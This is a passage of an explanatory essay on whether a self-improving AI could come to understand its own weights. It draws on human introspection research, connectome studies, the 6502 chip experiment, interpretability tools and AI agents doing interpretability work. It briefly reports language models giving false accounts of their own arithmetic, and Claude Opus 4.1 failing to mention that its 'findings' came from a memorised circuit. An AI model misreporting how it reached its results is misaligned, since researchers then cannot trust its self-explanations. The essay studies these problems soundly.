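If a = 1.5 and b = 1, a system with 100 times the starting capability can explain designs of complexity up to 100^1.5 = 1,000. Its own design has a complexity of 100, so it has ten times the ability it needs to understand itself. If a = 1 and b = 1.5, the same system can explain designs of complexity up to 100, but its own has a complexity of 1,000, so it falls short by a factor of ten. It could still explain an older system with a capability of about 21.5, since 21.5^1.5 is roughly 100. If a and b are equal, the ratio between the complexity a system can explain and the complexity of its own design is the same for every system, which is roughly Daniel's worry.

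So far we have generously assumed that the starting system could just about explain itself. Suppose instead that its design is 20 times too complex for it to understand, so that D = 20 × C^b. It then reaches self-understanding when C^(a − b) = 20. With a − b = 0.5, this happens at C = 20² = 400. With a − b = 0.1, it happens at C = 20^10, or about ten trillion. So even if greater intelligence makes self-understanding easier, a system could become vastly more capable than it was at the start before it understood itself.

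The proportionality thesis in David Chalmers's 2010 paper on the singularity holds that increases in intelligence always bring at least proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers used it to argue that each generation of AI could build a better one. But a designer can produce a better system without being able to explain it, and Chalmers expected that people could extend AI made by machine learning by improving the learning algorithm. The thesis could therefore be true even if the exponent b is greater than a, in which case each generation would be smarter than the last but understand less of itself.

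The thesis could also be false. Chalmers considered diminishing returns, where a 10 per cent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 per cent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Multiplied together (1.10 × 1.05 × 1.025 and so on), these gains total only about 21 per cent, however many generations follow. He found the thesis somewhat plausible, and noted that small differences in design ability between people, such as between Alan Turing and an average person, lead to large differences in what they design. David Thorstad complains that Chalmers supports the thesis only briefly, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of Thorstad's paper *Against the singularity hypothesis*. Turing also had colleagues and a century of mathematical logic to draw on, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of his intelligence.

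### Measuring the two exponents

To estimate a, researchers could give successive AI models the same networks, from tiny to large, and the same budget of time and computation. They would record the largest network each model could explain well enough to predict the effects of editing it. To estimate b, they would need to know how long an explanation of each model must be to pass the same test.

For example, suppose that capability rises tenfold and the largest explanation a model can produce grows from 1,000 components to 5,000. Then a = log10(5), or about 0.70. If the explanation needed to account for the model itself grows from 20,000 components to 60,000, then b = log10(3), or about 0.48. The share of itself that the model can explain rises from a twentieth to a twelfth. The choice of scale for capability matters less than it might seem, because measuring it by C² instead of C would halve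 both exponents and a would still be larger.

In practice, b is hard to measure because nobody can count the components of an explanation that nobody has. Counting the parts of the system instead can be badly misleading. The Global Priorities Institute notes that the best circuits went from 3,500 transistors in 1972 to 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but computers didn't become 33 million times more intelligent. If complexity meant the number of transistors, b would be far above 1. But much of a modern chip is repetition, which makes it no harder to explain, just as extra memory chips make a computer no harder to explain. An AI's weights may also contain a lot of repetition, or very little, and we can't tell which from the number of weights.

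Either exponent could change. A good theory of how networks compute could suddenly raise *a* for both humans and AIs, and developers could lower *b* by choosing designs that are easier to explain, though this might reduce performance somewhat.

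## What people know about their own brains

Humans are the only known general intelligence that has tried hard to understand itself. They have practised introspection since antiquity, and for a century and a half they have also studied the brain with microscopes and electrodes.

### Explaining one's own choices

Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people often don't know what made them choose or judge as they did. In one study, they asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The four pairs were identical, but people preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked about it directly, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

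In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon", and later named the first example of a category that came to mind. The pairs raised the frequency of related answers, such as "Tide" for a detergent, from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could still recall nearly all the pairs, but they explained their answers by saying that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it. When asked, about a third agreed that the pairs had probably had an effect. This doesn't show much insight, because for some words far more students reported an effect than the pairs could have affected.

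Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people answer such questions by asking themselves what would plausibly cause a person to act that way. If so, a stranger should answer equally well. Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on a job applicant. Some versions of the file included details such as her good looks or a spilled cup of coffee, and others left them out. The readers rated the applicant and said how each detail had affected their ratings. Other women, who never saw the file, guessed how such details would affect them.

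The readers' accounts of how they had judged her intelligence correlated 0.94 with the true effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, and the strangers' guesses correlated 0.98. For likeability, sympathy and flexibility, the readers' correlations were −0.31, 0.14 and 0.11, and the strangers did about as badly. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that even a highly accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's.

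The two psychologists acknowledged the weaknesses of these studies. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish, and the psychologists had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though they turned out to be no better than the participants at predicting what would matter. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) adds the objection that the stocking study asked about the causes of a decision, while introspection is supposed to reveal the deciding itself. A shopper might know that she was comparing the feel of the nylon without knowing that the order of the pairs had biased her. That seems a fair defence of introspection, but understanding one's own design requires knowing the causes too, since they are part of any explanation of how a system produces its behaviour.

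Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individual people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the face the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed only 13 per cent of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than 26 per cent by any measure. Some gave reasons that could only apply to the rejected face, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Raters who didn't know which explanations followed a swap judged those explanations to be as confident and detailed as the genuine ones. Johansson and colleagues call the effect choice blindness.

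The participants may have noticed the swaps and been too polite to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society that interviews afterwards had ruled this out, but Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues give reason to doubt it in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025). In their computer version of the experiment, 41 people judged colour photographs, with eight swaps each. Participants reported 56 per cent of the swaps. After learning of the trick, they correctly identified 83 per cent of the swaps they hadn't reported. Their pupils had also widened at unreported swaps, as pupils do when people are surprised. Of the ten participants who never reported a swap, nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted to making up reasons for choosing them.

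The evidence that people notice swaps they don't report is weaker for faces, which Johansson and colleagues used. In a second experiment with 23 people and black-and-white faces, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they hadn't reported. People's pupils might also widen from surprise they aren't aware of, though Grassi and colleagues think this unlikely. They say their results may not fully apply to the card-trick version. So choice blindness is probably real but less common than the 2005 figures suggest, and some of what looked like confabulation was people playing along.

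The most extreme confabulations come from patients whose surgeons had cut the fibres connecting the two halves of the brain to treat severe epilepsy. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga showed one of them a chicken claw, which only the left half of the brain could see, and a snow scene, which only the right half could see. The patient then pointed to matching cards, choosing a chicken with the right hand, which the left half controls, and a shovel with the left hand. Only the left half can talk, and it hadn't seen the snow. Gazzaniga recounts on a Planetary Society page that the patient, asked about the shovel, answered at once that "you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed". Macmillan's *Our Divided Brain*, a textbook chapter, describes a similar case in which experimenters send the order "Walk" to the right half only. The patient gets up and, if asked why, says he is going to get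 a Coke.

Only a dozen or so split-brain patients have taken part in most of the research, according to Discover's *the last of the split brain patients*. Their surgery also cut the connection through which the talking half of the brain would normally have learned the real reason for the patient's actions. These cases are good evidence that a brain can produce a false explanation fluently and without any feeling of guessing, but they don't show how often people with intact brains do the same. Language models have also given false accounts of how they did a sum.

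### What people report well

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know what they are attending to and sensing, and that they know more than any observer about their own emotions and plans. In 1984 the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon went further and argued that verbal reports should again become a rich source of data about thinking, a position that *Preliminary Comments Designed to Suspend* sets against Nisbett and Wilson's. Ericsson and Simon trusted what people say is passing through their minds while they work on a problem more than the explanations they give afterwards.

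Later evidence suggests that some introspection about choices is accurate too. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), Morris, Carlson and colleagues gave people 100 choices between two homes to rent, which differed in nine features, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. Participants then said how much each feature had influenced them, and the researchers estimated its influence from their choices. The average correlation between the reported and estimated influence was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, and it was 0.57 for choices between real films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

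This study also included the outside observers that Nisbett and Wilson had asked for. Each observer saw all of one person's choices and earned more money for accurate judgments. The observers' average correlations were still lower than people's own, by 0.17 for homes and 0.25 for films. People therefore seem to have known something about their choices that they couldn't have learned by watching themselves choose. Morris and colleagues also cite evidence that people are often more confident in their better decisions. Carlson (2023) reports a similar advantage over observers when people describe their own motives, but also a bias, in that people who fell short of their own standards misstated how generous they had been.

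These tasks suited introspection. The homes differed in a few features that were already described in words, and the experimenters told people at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The stocking study involved an influence that nobody would think of. The two results are compatible if people can report what they considered but not influences that never came to mind.

Even the best of these reports describe what mattered to a person, not the mechanism that made it matter. Someone can say that the kitchen counted twice as much as the traffic, but not which neurons stored that preference or how they combined it with the others. Nisbett and Wilson tell of an acquaintance who was asked how he had just remembered his mother's maiden name. He was sure he had done it by thinking of his uncle's surname, which was the same. This doesn't explain how he remembered his uncle's surname, so he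 had mistaken an intermediate result for the process.

No experiment on either side of this debate has found anyone who could report the firing of a neuron, or the steps by which she recognises a face. Scientists have learned about those steps by studying brains from the outside. In 2017, Le Chang and Doris Tsao recorded about 200 neurons in the face-recognising areas of macaque brains. They found that each neuron fired faster as a face changed in one particular direction, in a space of about 50 measurements of shape and appearance, and hardly responded to changes at right angles to it. From the neurons' activity, they could draw a good likeness of the face the monkey was looking at. People have always recognised faces, but introspection had given them no hint of anything like this.

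### The wiring diagram of a worm

People can study the brain's machinery from the outside, and the natural first step is to map it. In 1986 John White, Sydney Brenner and two colleagues published a nearly complete wiring diagram, or connectome, of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*. They sliced worms into thousands of thin sections, photographed these under an electron microscope and traced each nerve fibre by eye from one photograph to the next. The worm has 302 neurons and about 5,000 chemical connections between them.

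The map helped explain some reflexes. The worm backs away when something touches its head and moves forward when something touches its tail. Martin Chalfie and colleagues used the wiring to guess which neurons carry the signal from skin to muscle, killed those neurons one type at a time with a laser, and watched which response disappeared. This gave them an account of the touch reflex that a student can follow from start to finish.

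Forty years later, nobody can derive everything the worm does from the diagram. The diagram shows which neurons touch, but not how strongly one affects another or, in many cases, whether the effect is to excite or quiet it. Neurons also release chemicals that drift to neurons they aren't wired to. In 2023 Francesco Randi, Andrew Leifer and colleagues used light to switch on the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded, covering more than 23,000 pairs. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because of these drifting chemicals.

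A mind can be hard to explain without being complicated. Much of the difficulty with the worm came from its tiny neurons and from a map that left out important quantities, whereas a file of network weights omits no such quantities.

### Larger maps

In October 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the connectome, or wiring map, of a whole adult fruit fly brain, which has 139,255 neurons and about 50 million connections. Software did most of the tracing, and hundreds of people corrected its mistakes. Researchers also used software to predict which chemical messenger each neuron uses, and so whether it is likely to excite or inhibit the neurons it connects to.

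Philip Shiu and colleagues used this map to build a simulation in which every neuron was the same simple unit. When they switched on the simulated neurons that taste sugar, activity spread to the neurons that make the fly extend its mouthparts to feed. Experiments on real flies confirmed many of the simulation's predictions about which other neurons take part in feeding. The model was surprisingly accurate given that it ignores most differences between neurons, though the path from taste to muscle in feeding is short.

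Janne Lappalainen, Srinivas Turaga and colleagues filled in the missing quantities by training. They built a network with the wiring of part of the fly's visual system, then used gradient descent to set the unknown connection strengths so that the network could detect motion. The simulated cells responded much as real ones do, in agreement with 26 earlier studies, although the researchers hadn't trained the network on any recordings from flies. So people can learn far more from a wiring diagram when they also know what the circuit is for. But the model is itself a trained network, and predicting what a cell will do is only part of explaining why the circuit works.

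In April 2025 the MICrONS project released a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and about 523 million connections. Before slicing the tissue, the researchers had recorded the activity of about 75,000 of its neurons while the mouse watched videos. They found that neurons that respond to similar things are more likely to connect with each other than with other neurons whose fibres pass equally close. In October 2025 another team posted a map of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has more than 166,000 neurons and includes the nerve cord that controls the legs and wings. Researchers can now trace a signal from eye to leg and compare the circuits of males and females.

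These maps have sped up the kind of work Chalfie did on touch, and researchers have used them to explain particular circuits. No one has yet used one to explain a whole brain, even a fly's.

### A chip that was already understood

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested whether good enough data would let neuroscientists explain the brain. They applied the methods of neuroscience to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I and other early home computers. Engineers understand this chip at every level. It has registers that hold numbers, a unit that adds them, and a decoder that turns each instruction into signals for the other parts. If the methods worked, they should find these components.

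Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and built a simulation of its 3,510 transistors. Jonas and Kording ran Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall on the simulation and treated each game as a behaviour. They had a perfect wiring diagram and could record every transistor at every moment without error.

Jonas and Kording first removed transistors one at a time, as a neuroscientist might study the effects of brain damage. Some removals stopped all the games, some had no noticeable effect, and some stopped only one game, which could mislead someone into thinking that a transistor was specifically for Donkey Kong. The researchers also compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest point on the screen. Some transistors seemed tuned to a particular brightness, as neurons in the visual system are, though none of them represents brightness. Averaging the activity over regions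 of the chip gave rhythms that looked like those of a brain. A method for finding patterns shared by many transistors did identify the chip's clock and the signal for reading and writing memory, but it didn't show what the chip did with them.

Every measurement was correct, but the researchers would have drawn the wrong conclusions from them. Suppose a transistor carries a one from the fourth binary digit to the fifth when the chip adds two numbers. A game that adds 9 and 8 needs this carry because the sum is more than 15, but a game that only adds numbers like 1 and 2 doesn't. Removing the transistor breaks only the first game, so the transistor looks like a part for playing that game. But its real job has nothing to do with games, and describing that job requires the idea of a carry, which appears nowhere in the recordings.

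A neuroscientist could fairly object that nobody would study a brain this way for long. Three games are a poor set of experiments, because thousands of things change at once in each. In the example, someone who could choose the numbers would soon find that the transistor mattered only when the last four digits added up to 16 or more, and could then predict its effect on sums she hadn't tried. People designed the chip, so it can be understood, and Jonas and Kording's result is evidence only against a particular set of methods, and perhaps against the hope that collecting large amounts of data is enough to explain a system.

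### Does the human case carry over to AI?

Humans show that general intelligence doesn't require understanding one's own machinery. Aristotle founded formal logic while believing that the brain's job was to cool the blood. People later worked out calculus and the structure of the atom while knowing almost nothing about how neurons compute. A defender of the seed AI could answer that this only covers intelligence up to the human level, and that a system far above it might find its own design easy to understand. That is possible, but we have no example of a general intelligence that had to understand itself first.

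The analogy is a much worse guide to whether an AI would remain ignorant of itself. People may be ignorant of the brain largely because nobody can copy a living brain, pause it, read every connection exactly, or change one connection and rerun the same thought. An AI with the file of its weights wouldn't face these obstacles.

But Jonas and Kording had perfect access to their simulated chip, and the standard methods still didn't reveal the adder. So part of the difficulty of explaining brains would probably remain even if neuroscientists had the same access to them.

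Perfect access makes it easy to test an idea once somebody has had it, but not to test every possibility. The chip has 3,510 transistors to remove one at a time, but about 6.2 million pairs. A network with a trillion weights has about 5 × 10^23 pairs, and most of its abilities presumably depend on far more than two weights at a time. Researchers first need some way to group the weights into meaningful parts. For the chip, people already had the idea of an adder, but nobody has a list of the parts to look for in a trained network, and some of them may have no counterpart in anything people have designed.

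An AI might be better than people at inventing such ideas, and it could test them on thousands of copies of itself. It could also accept thousands of false explanations if the numbers looked convincing, much as someone might wrongly conclude that a transistor is specific to Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording recommended that neuroscientists try their methods on systems like the 6502 microprocessor, where someone can check the answer. An AI that offered an explanation of its own weights could take the same kind of test by first explaining a network that people already understood but it did not.

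## How much of a large network researchers can explain

Researchers don't have a list of a large network's parts, but they can train a network with so few connections that its parts are easier to see. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) did this at OpenAI with small language models trained to predict Python code.

### A circuit explained from start to finish

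Almost every weight in an ordinary network is nonzero, so each neuron affects many others. Gao and colleagues set all but the largest weights to zero after every training step. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero.

In Python, quoted text can begin with a single or double quotation mark but must end with the same kind. To find out how one model gets this right, researchers searched for the smallest part of it that could still do the task. They removed pieces by freezing each one's activation at its average value, so that it no longer carried information about the particular text. The part they found had nine connections between 12 nodes, which are neurons or other places where the network holds a single number.

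The circuit works in two steps. In the first layer, one neuron becomes positive at any opening quotation mark, and another becomes positive at a double mark and negative at a single one. Later in the network, an attention head scores each earlier position in the text and copies information to the current position, mostly from those with high scores. The first neuron supplies the score, so the head copies from the opening mark, and the second neuron supplies the number it copies. The model writes a double mark if that number is positive and a single one if it is negative.

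A second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far, and another detects a nested list when that average is high enough. Suppose the signal is 1 at each opening bracket and 0 elsewhere. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2 and one gives 0.1, so a threshold of 0.15 separates them. But two opening brackets in 40 tokens give an average of only 0.05, which should cause the model to write a single bracket by mistake.

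Gao and colleagues found that the model does make this mistake on long lists. They also got it to write two brackets after a simple list by putting unmatched brackets in a comment before the list. Ordinary networks of similar ability failed on long lists too. These results are much better evidence than Jonas and Kording got by removing transistors, because the explanation correctly predicted behaviour that nobody had used to find it.

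The circuits in Gao and colleagues' sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary networks that predicted text equally well. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times more computation for the same ability, and the researchers think such models are unlikely ever to match the best ones. They struggled to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They chose three circuits that looked simple, and each still took about a day of a researcher's time. On harder tasks, concepts were often spread over several nodes that also did other jobs.

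A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), reports that a substantial fraction of the remaining weights can be explained one at a time, which isn't true of ordinary models. An AI could build a successor that was easier to read in this way, but would still need another method for its own weights. Gao and colleagues tried an approach that might help, training a sparse model alongside an ordinary one with a translator between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations, the ordinary model became much more likely to write the other mark.

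### Separating the features of an ordinary network

The most common method for ordinary networks is a sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller kind of network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It turns a list of activations into a much longer list of features, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. If x is the list of activations, f the list of features and x̂ the rebuilt version, then a simple sparse autoencoder computes

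f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), x̂ = W₂f + b₂,

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to reduce

|x − x̂|² + λ × (sum of the features).

The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The number λ sets the balance between them.

The second term matters because of superposition. Suppose a network uses only two activations to represent three concepts, in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The activations (−1, 1.73) could be 2 units of the second concept alone, or 1 unit of the first, 3 of the second and 1 of the third. The second term is 2λ for the one-concept description and 5λ for the three-concept description, so training pushes toward the one-concept description. This works only if the network uses few concepts at a time.

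To label a feature, researchers collect texts in which it is strongly active and look for what they have in common. By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, researchers were extracting features from networks with billions of weights. But the features can be at the wrong level of detail. For *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues wrote 12 prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completed with the word "during". A general feature for saying "during" would have been active on all 12, but no feature was.

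A label is also only a guess until someone changes the activation and checks how the output changes. In activation patching, researchers run the network on two inputs, such as "Ann and Tom met, and Tom gave a cup to" and the same sentence with the names swapped. They then copy one component's activation from the second run into the first. If the network now completes the first sentence with "Tom" instead of "Ann", that component carried information that determined the answer.

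### Tracing one answer

Knowing the features isn't enough to know how one leads to another. To trace these links, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic used transcoders, which are like sparse autoencoders except that they predict the output of a layer of neurons from its input. The researchers can then replace the neurons with the transcoder's features and calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later one. They multiply the earlier feature's activation by the strength of its connection to the later one. For example, a feature with an activation of 4 and a connection strength of 0.5 contributes 2.

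An attribution graph is a diagram of how a network got from one prompt to one answer. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so researchers remove the nodes that matter least. This typically removes nine-tenths of the nodes and a fifth of what the graph explained.

In the companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for capitals to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the model answered "Sacramento". So the model does work out the state before the city, although the researchers also found a direct connection from Dallas to Austin, which looks like a memorised shortcut.

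### How much is left over

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave "satisfying insight" for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in those cases, they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The one-quarter figure is their own rough judgement of one small model released in 2024, so the share could be different for the far more capable models of 2026. Researchers at several other organisations, including Google DeepMind and EleutherAI, have since replicated and extended the method, according to Neuronpedia.

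Ameisen and colleagues measured the gap more exactly in an experimental model with 18 layers. When they replaced its neurons with 10 million transcoder features, the most likely next token stayed the same on 50 per cent of prompts. This was a fairly hard test, because they had left out prompts on which the model was wrong or very confident. In the graphs for this model, they could trace about 61 per cent of the influence on the answer back to the prompt through features. The rest passed through error nodes, which represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

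Sometimes the part researchers can't explain is the part that matters. When someone disguised a request for malicious software with odd spelling and capital letters, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused. Almost every node on the disguised words was an error node, so Ameisen and colleagues couldn't tell what had triggered the refusal. The graphs also don't explain the behaviour of attention heads. When asked which of three years the Second World War ended in, the model picked (B), 1945. The graph shows that it answered "B" because a feature marked B as the correct option, but not how the model identified 1945 as correct.

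A graph can also look complete and be wrong. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests Anthropic's kind of transcoder on a toy network whose real circuit is known. The transcoder could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of single steps that gave the same answers, and the penalty on using many features encouraged this. The evidence that this happens in real language models is still preliminary, but Ameisen and colleagues had noticed something similar. With a simpler transcoder, features for Copenhagen and Denmark appeared to activate each other in turn over many layers, and the graphs from the cross-layer transcoder didn't show this.

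If an AI's explanation of itself reproduces its answers, that is some evidence for the explanation, but a false explanation could reproduce them too. To test the explanation, the AI would need to change parts of a copy of itself and check that the copy's behavior changed as the explanation predicted. Ameisen and colleagues ran this kind of test on a language model. They found that one layer after a change, their replacement model responded much like the original, but the differences grew over later layers.

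### Control without an explanation

Barez and colleagues warn that the gap between what models can do and what people understand about them may widen as models grow. They also say it isn't clear that current methods are good enough for the dangerous failures that behavioural tests miss. Still, a 2026 case study shows that partial knowledge can be useful.

Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, studied a language model with 7 billion weights as it used live websites. At each step the model had to choose an action from a list, but 32.6 per cent of the time it invented one, such as typing into a search box that didn't exist. The researchers trained a probe, a simple formula that detects a pattern in the model's activations. Before the model had written anything, the probe could predict fairly well whether the action would be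 invented. Given one invented action and one real one, it ranked them correctly 80 per cent of the time.

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction corrected 85 per cent of the invented actions and spoiled 7 per cent of the valid ones. In a thousand actions, it would correct about 277 and spoil 47. But the researchers couldn't find a circuit behind the failure. Adjusting the components that seemed responsible fixed at most 8.9 per cent of cases, and the researchers found no features that explained the mistakes when they used sparse autoencoders. Pushing along the probe's direction also became much less effective when the prompt listed the actions slightly differently.

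A system could improve itself considerably with methods like this, since fixing a fault doesn't always require knowing its cause. A doctor can lower a fever without identifying the infection. But someone who doesn't know why a fix works can't tell when a change in conditions, such as the change in the list's format here, will make it stop working.

### AI agents as interpretability researchers

Much interpretability research consists of repeatedly guessing what a component does, designing and running an experiment, and revising the guess. Two teams have tested whether language models that can write code and run experiments can do this work, though neither asked a model to explain its own network.

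Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested an agent on 84 small networks whose workings people already knew. The networks' makers started with short programs for tasks such as counting and sorting, converted each into a transformer, and retrained it so that its weights looked more natural while the circuit stayed the same. This is close to testing an investigator on the 6502 chip, whose design is also known. The researchers told the agent which components formed the circuit, and it had to say what each one did and what task the whole circuit performed.

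The agent gave each of the 163 components one of five general labels, such as "aggregator" for one that combines information from several positions. It also wrote a description of each component and of the task. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, two of the four models that ran the agent, graded all the descriptions. The researchers kept the lower grade, partly to limit any bias a model might have towards its own work. A perfect score in each column is 1.

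| Model running the agent | Component labels | Component descriptions | Task descriptions | Code that ran without error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.62 |

The label scores are less impressive than they look, because the most common label, "mapper", was right for 72 of the 163 components, and an agent that always gave it would have scored 0.44. Describing what a component does in its particular circuit was much harder, and the best model scored only 0.59. The stronger models usually started with sensible guesses and went wrong later, when they designed incomplete tests, wrote code that failed, or ended without settling on an answer.

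The agents could also explain part of a naturally trained network. Khan and colleagues gave two of them a known circuit of ten components that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Claude Sonnet 4.6 explained eight components correctly, while GPT-5.4 explained six correctly and three partly.

In naturally trained networks, though, it is hard to be sure that an agent worked out an explanation itself. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.1 to explain six circuits already described in published papers. It seemed to do nearly as well as the experts. The researchers then asked it, without any experiments, what it knew about the circuit that identifies who receives something in sentences like the one about Ann and Tom. It listed the circuit's components by number and said what each did.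 It had evidently learned this from the literature, but it hadn't mentioned recognising the circuit during the task, and its explanations still contained errors.

When Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled data into the experimental results, the model's explanations became much worse once the scrambled share passed 70 per cent, so it was using the experiments to some extent and not relying only on memory. But letting it choose its own experiments gave no consistent advantage over giving it a fixed set of results. Reliance on memory could be a worse problem for an AI explaining itself, since it may have read a great deal about networks like itself and could mistake what it remembers for what it has found.

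The published explanations weren't fully reliable either. Experts had described one attention head as copying from the previous token, but when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 passages of ordinary text, the previous token got the most attention in only 42 per cent of cases. They therefore proposed a test that doesn't need an expert's answer. If two components do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the network's output. For the circuit that Claude had memorised, random groupings of components scored −0.28 on this test, the agent's groupings averaged 0.03 and the experts' grouping scored 0.21.

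### Would a more capable AI do better?

The weakest model in Khan and colleagues' test, an open model with 30 billion weights, scored lowest on all three kinds of explanation, which suggests that general ability helps. But none of the other three models was best at everything. GPT-5.4 designed the soundest tests but wrote the worst component descriptions of those three, perhaps partly because nearly half of its code failed to run. Four models from different companies are too few to establish a trend, and newer models may do better.

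Neither team set out to measure the exponent *a* in the toy model, the rate at which the complexity a system can explain grows with its ability. Khan and colleagues' circuits had at most ten components, and the largest circuit in Haklay and colleagues' study had 64 attention heads. In both studies, people had already found the circuits, but an AI studying itself would have to find them without help in a far bigger network.

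Running more and faster copies of an AI would help with some of this. Lindsey and colleagues say that a trained person can usually get the overall picture from a good graph in one or two hours, so a thousand copies of an equally skilled AI could do the same for a thousand graphs in that time. But an AI that uses today's tools starts from the same data as human researchers, and more copies won't recover what the tools leave out. Gao and colleagues suspect that the lack of good basic units for describing a network is the main limit on automated research of this kind. If they are right, a superhuman AI would have to be better than people at inventing such units, not just faster at applying existing ones. Gao and colleagues also acknowledge that capable models may do complex tasks in ways that no simple description fits, in which case better units might not be enough.

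How much an AI would have to learn about itself depends on what we count as understanding. From labels for its features, it would learn roughly which concepts it uses. Knowing the bracket circuit is a fuller kind of understanding, because someone who knows it can predict the model's mistakes on lists the model has never seen. By Lillicrap and Kording's standard, that person should also be able to write a replacement for the circuit that works without training. For closing a quotation, this takes a few lines of code. Researchers could ask an AI to write such code for any circuit it claims to understand, then replace the circuit with the code and check whether the network still works.

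## AI systems that read the weights of other networks

The agents in those interpretability studies worked on circuits that people had already found. In November 2026, four MIT researchers, Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab, reported a more direct approach, which they called weight-space programming. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the raw weights of other networks and asked it to describe what the networks did, repair them, or write new ones from scratch. According to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, their report, *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, appeared on 2 November with the prompts, code and edited networks, so others could start checking the claims almost immediately.

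### Naming the game

The simplest test used small networks trained to play Pong, Pac-Man, Breakout or Freeway. Each network saw a 10 × 10 board as several grids of numbers, such as one for the player's piece, one for moving objects and one for rewards. The prompt explained what each grid stood for but didn't name the game. Astra got the weights as plain text and couldn't run code or the network, but it named the games correctly.

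Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) at the Alan Turing Institute spent three days repeating and extending the work. Their paper, *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, reports that Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 each named the game in all 12 attempts. When the researchers shuffled the numbers within each matrix, both models did no better than guessing, so the answers came from the weights and not just from hints in the prompt.

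Most of the useful information turned out to be in the first layer, and gradient descent explains why. A first-layer weight w multiplies one input x, and the slope of the loss with respect to that weight is

∂L/∂w = x × (∂L/∂s),

where s is the sum that the neuron computes. If the paddle never appears in a certain square, x is always 0 there. The slope is then 0 too, and the weight stays close to the small random value it started with. Weights for squares that the paddle does visit grow during training, which leaves a rough picture of where each kind of object has been. People can see it too. The blogger Sean Goedecke turned the first layer into a heatmap with a few lines of code, and in the Turing team's version the paddle's row in Breakout and the maze in Pac-Man are easy to spot.

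Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three games of their own choosing to test whether Astra could read more than this picture. One game was Whac-A-Mole, in which the player walks to a mole and hits it by choosing the "do nothing" action. Astra found the nine holes and named the game in all three runs. An earlier network, trained much less, had used only six of the holes, and Astra found exactly those six. But it wrongly inferred that the player collected a mole by stepping on it.

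In another game the player is an asteroid falling towards a spaceship that shoots at it. Astra correctly described a descent past moving hazards to a moving target, but it didn't notice that the ship fires the hazards, and it called the game Frogger. It did better in one of three runs on the third game, a shooter whose player never leaves the middle row. It reasoned that "up" and "down" had strong weights and must do something other than move the player, so they probably fired shots. It gave this answer 64 per cent confidence. It did not reach this answer in the other two runs.

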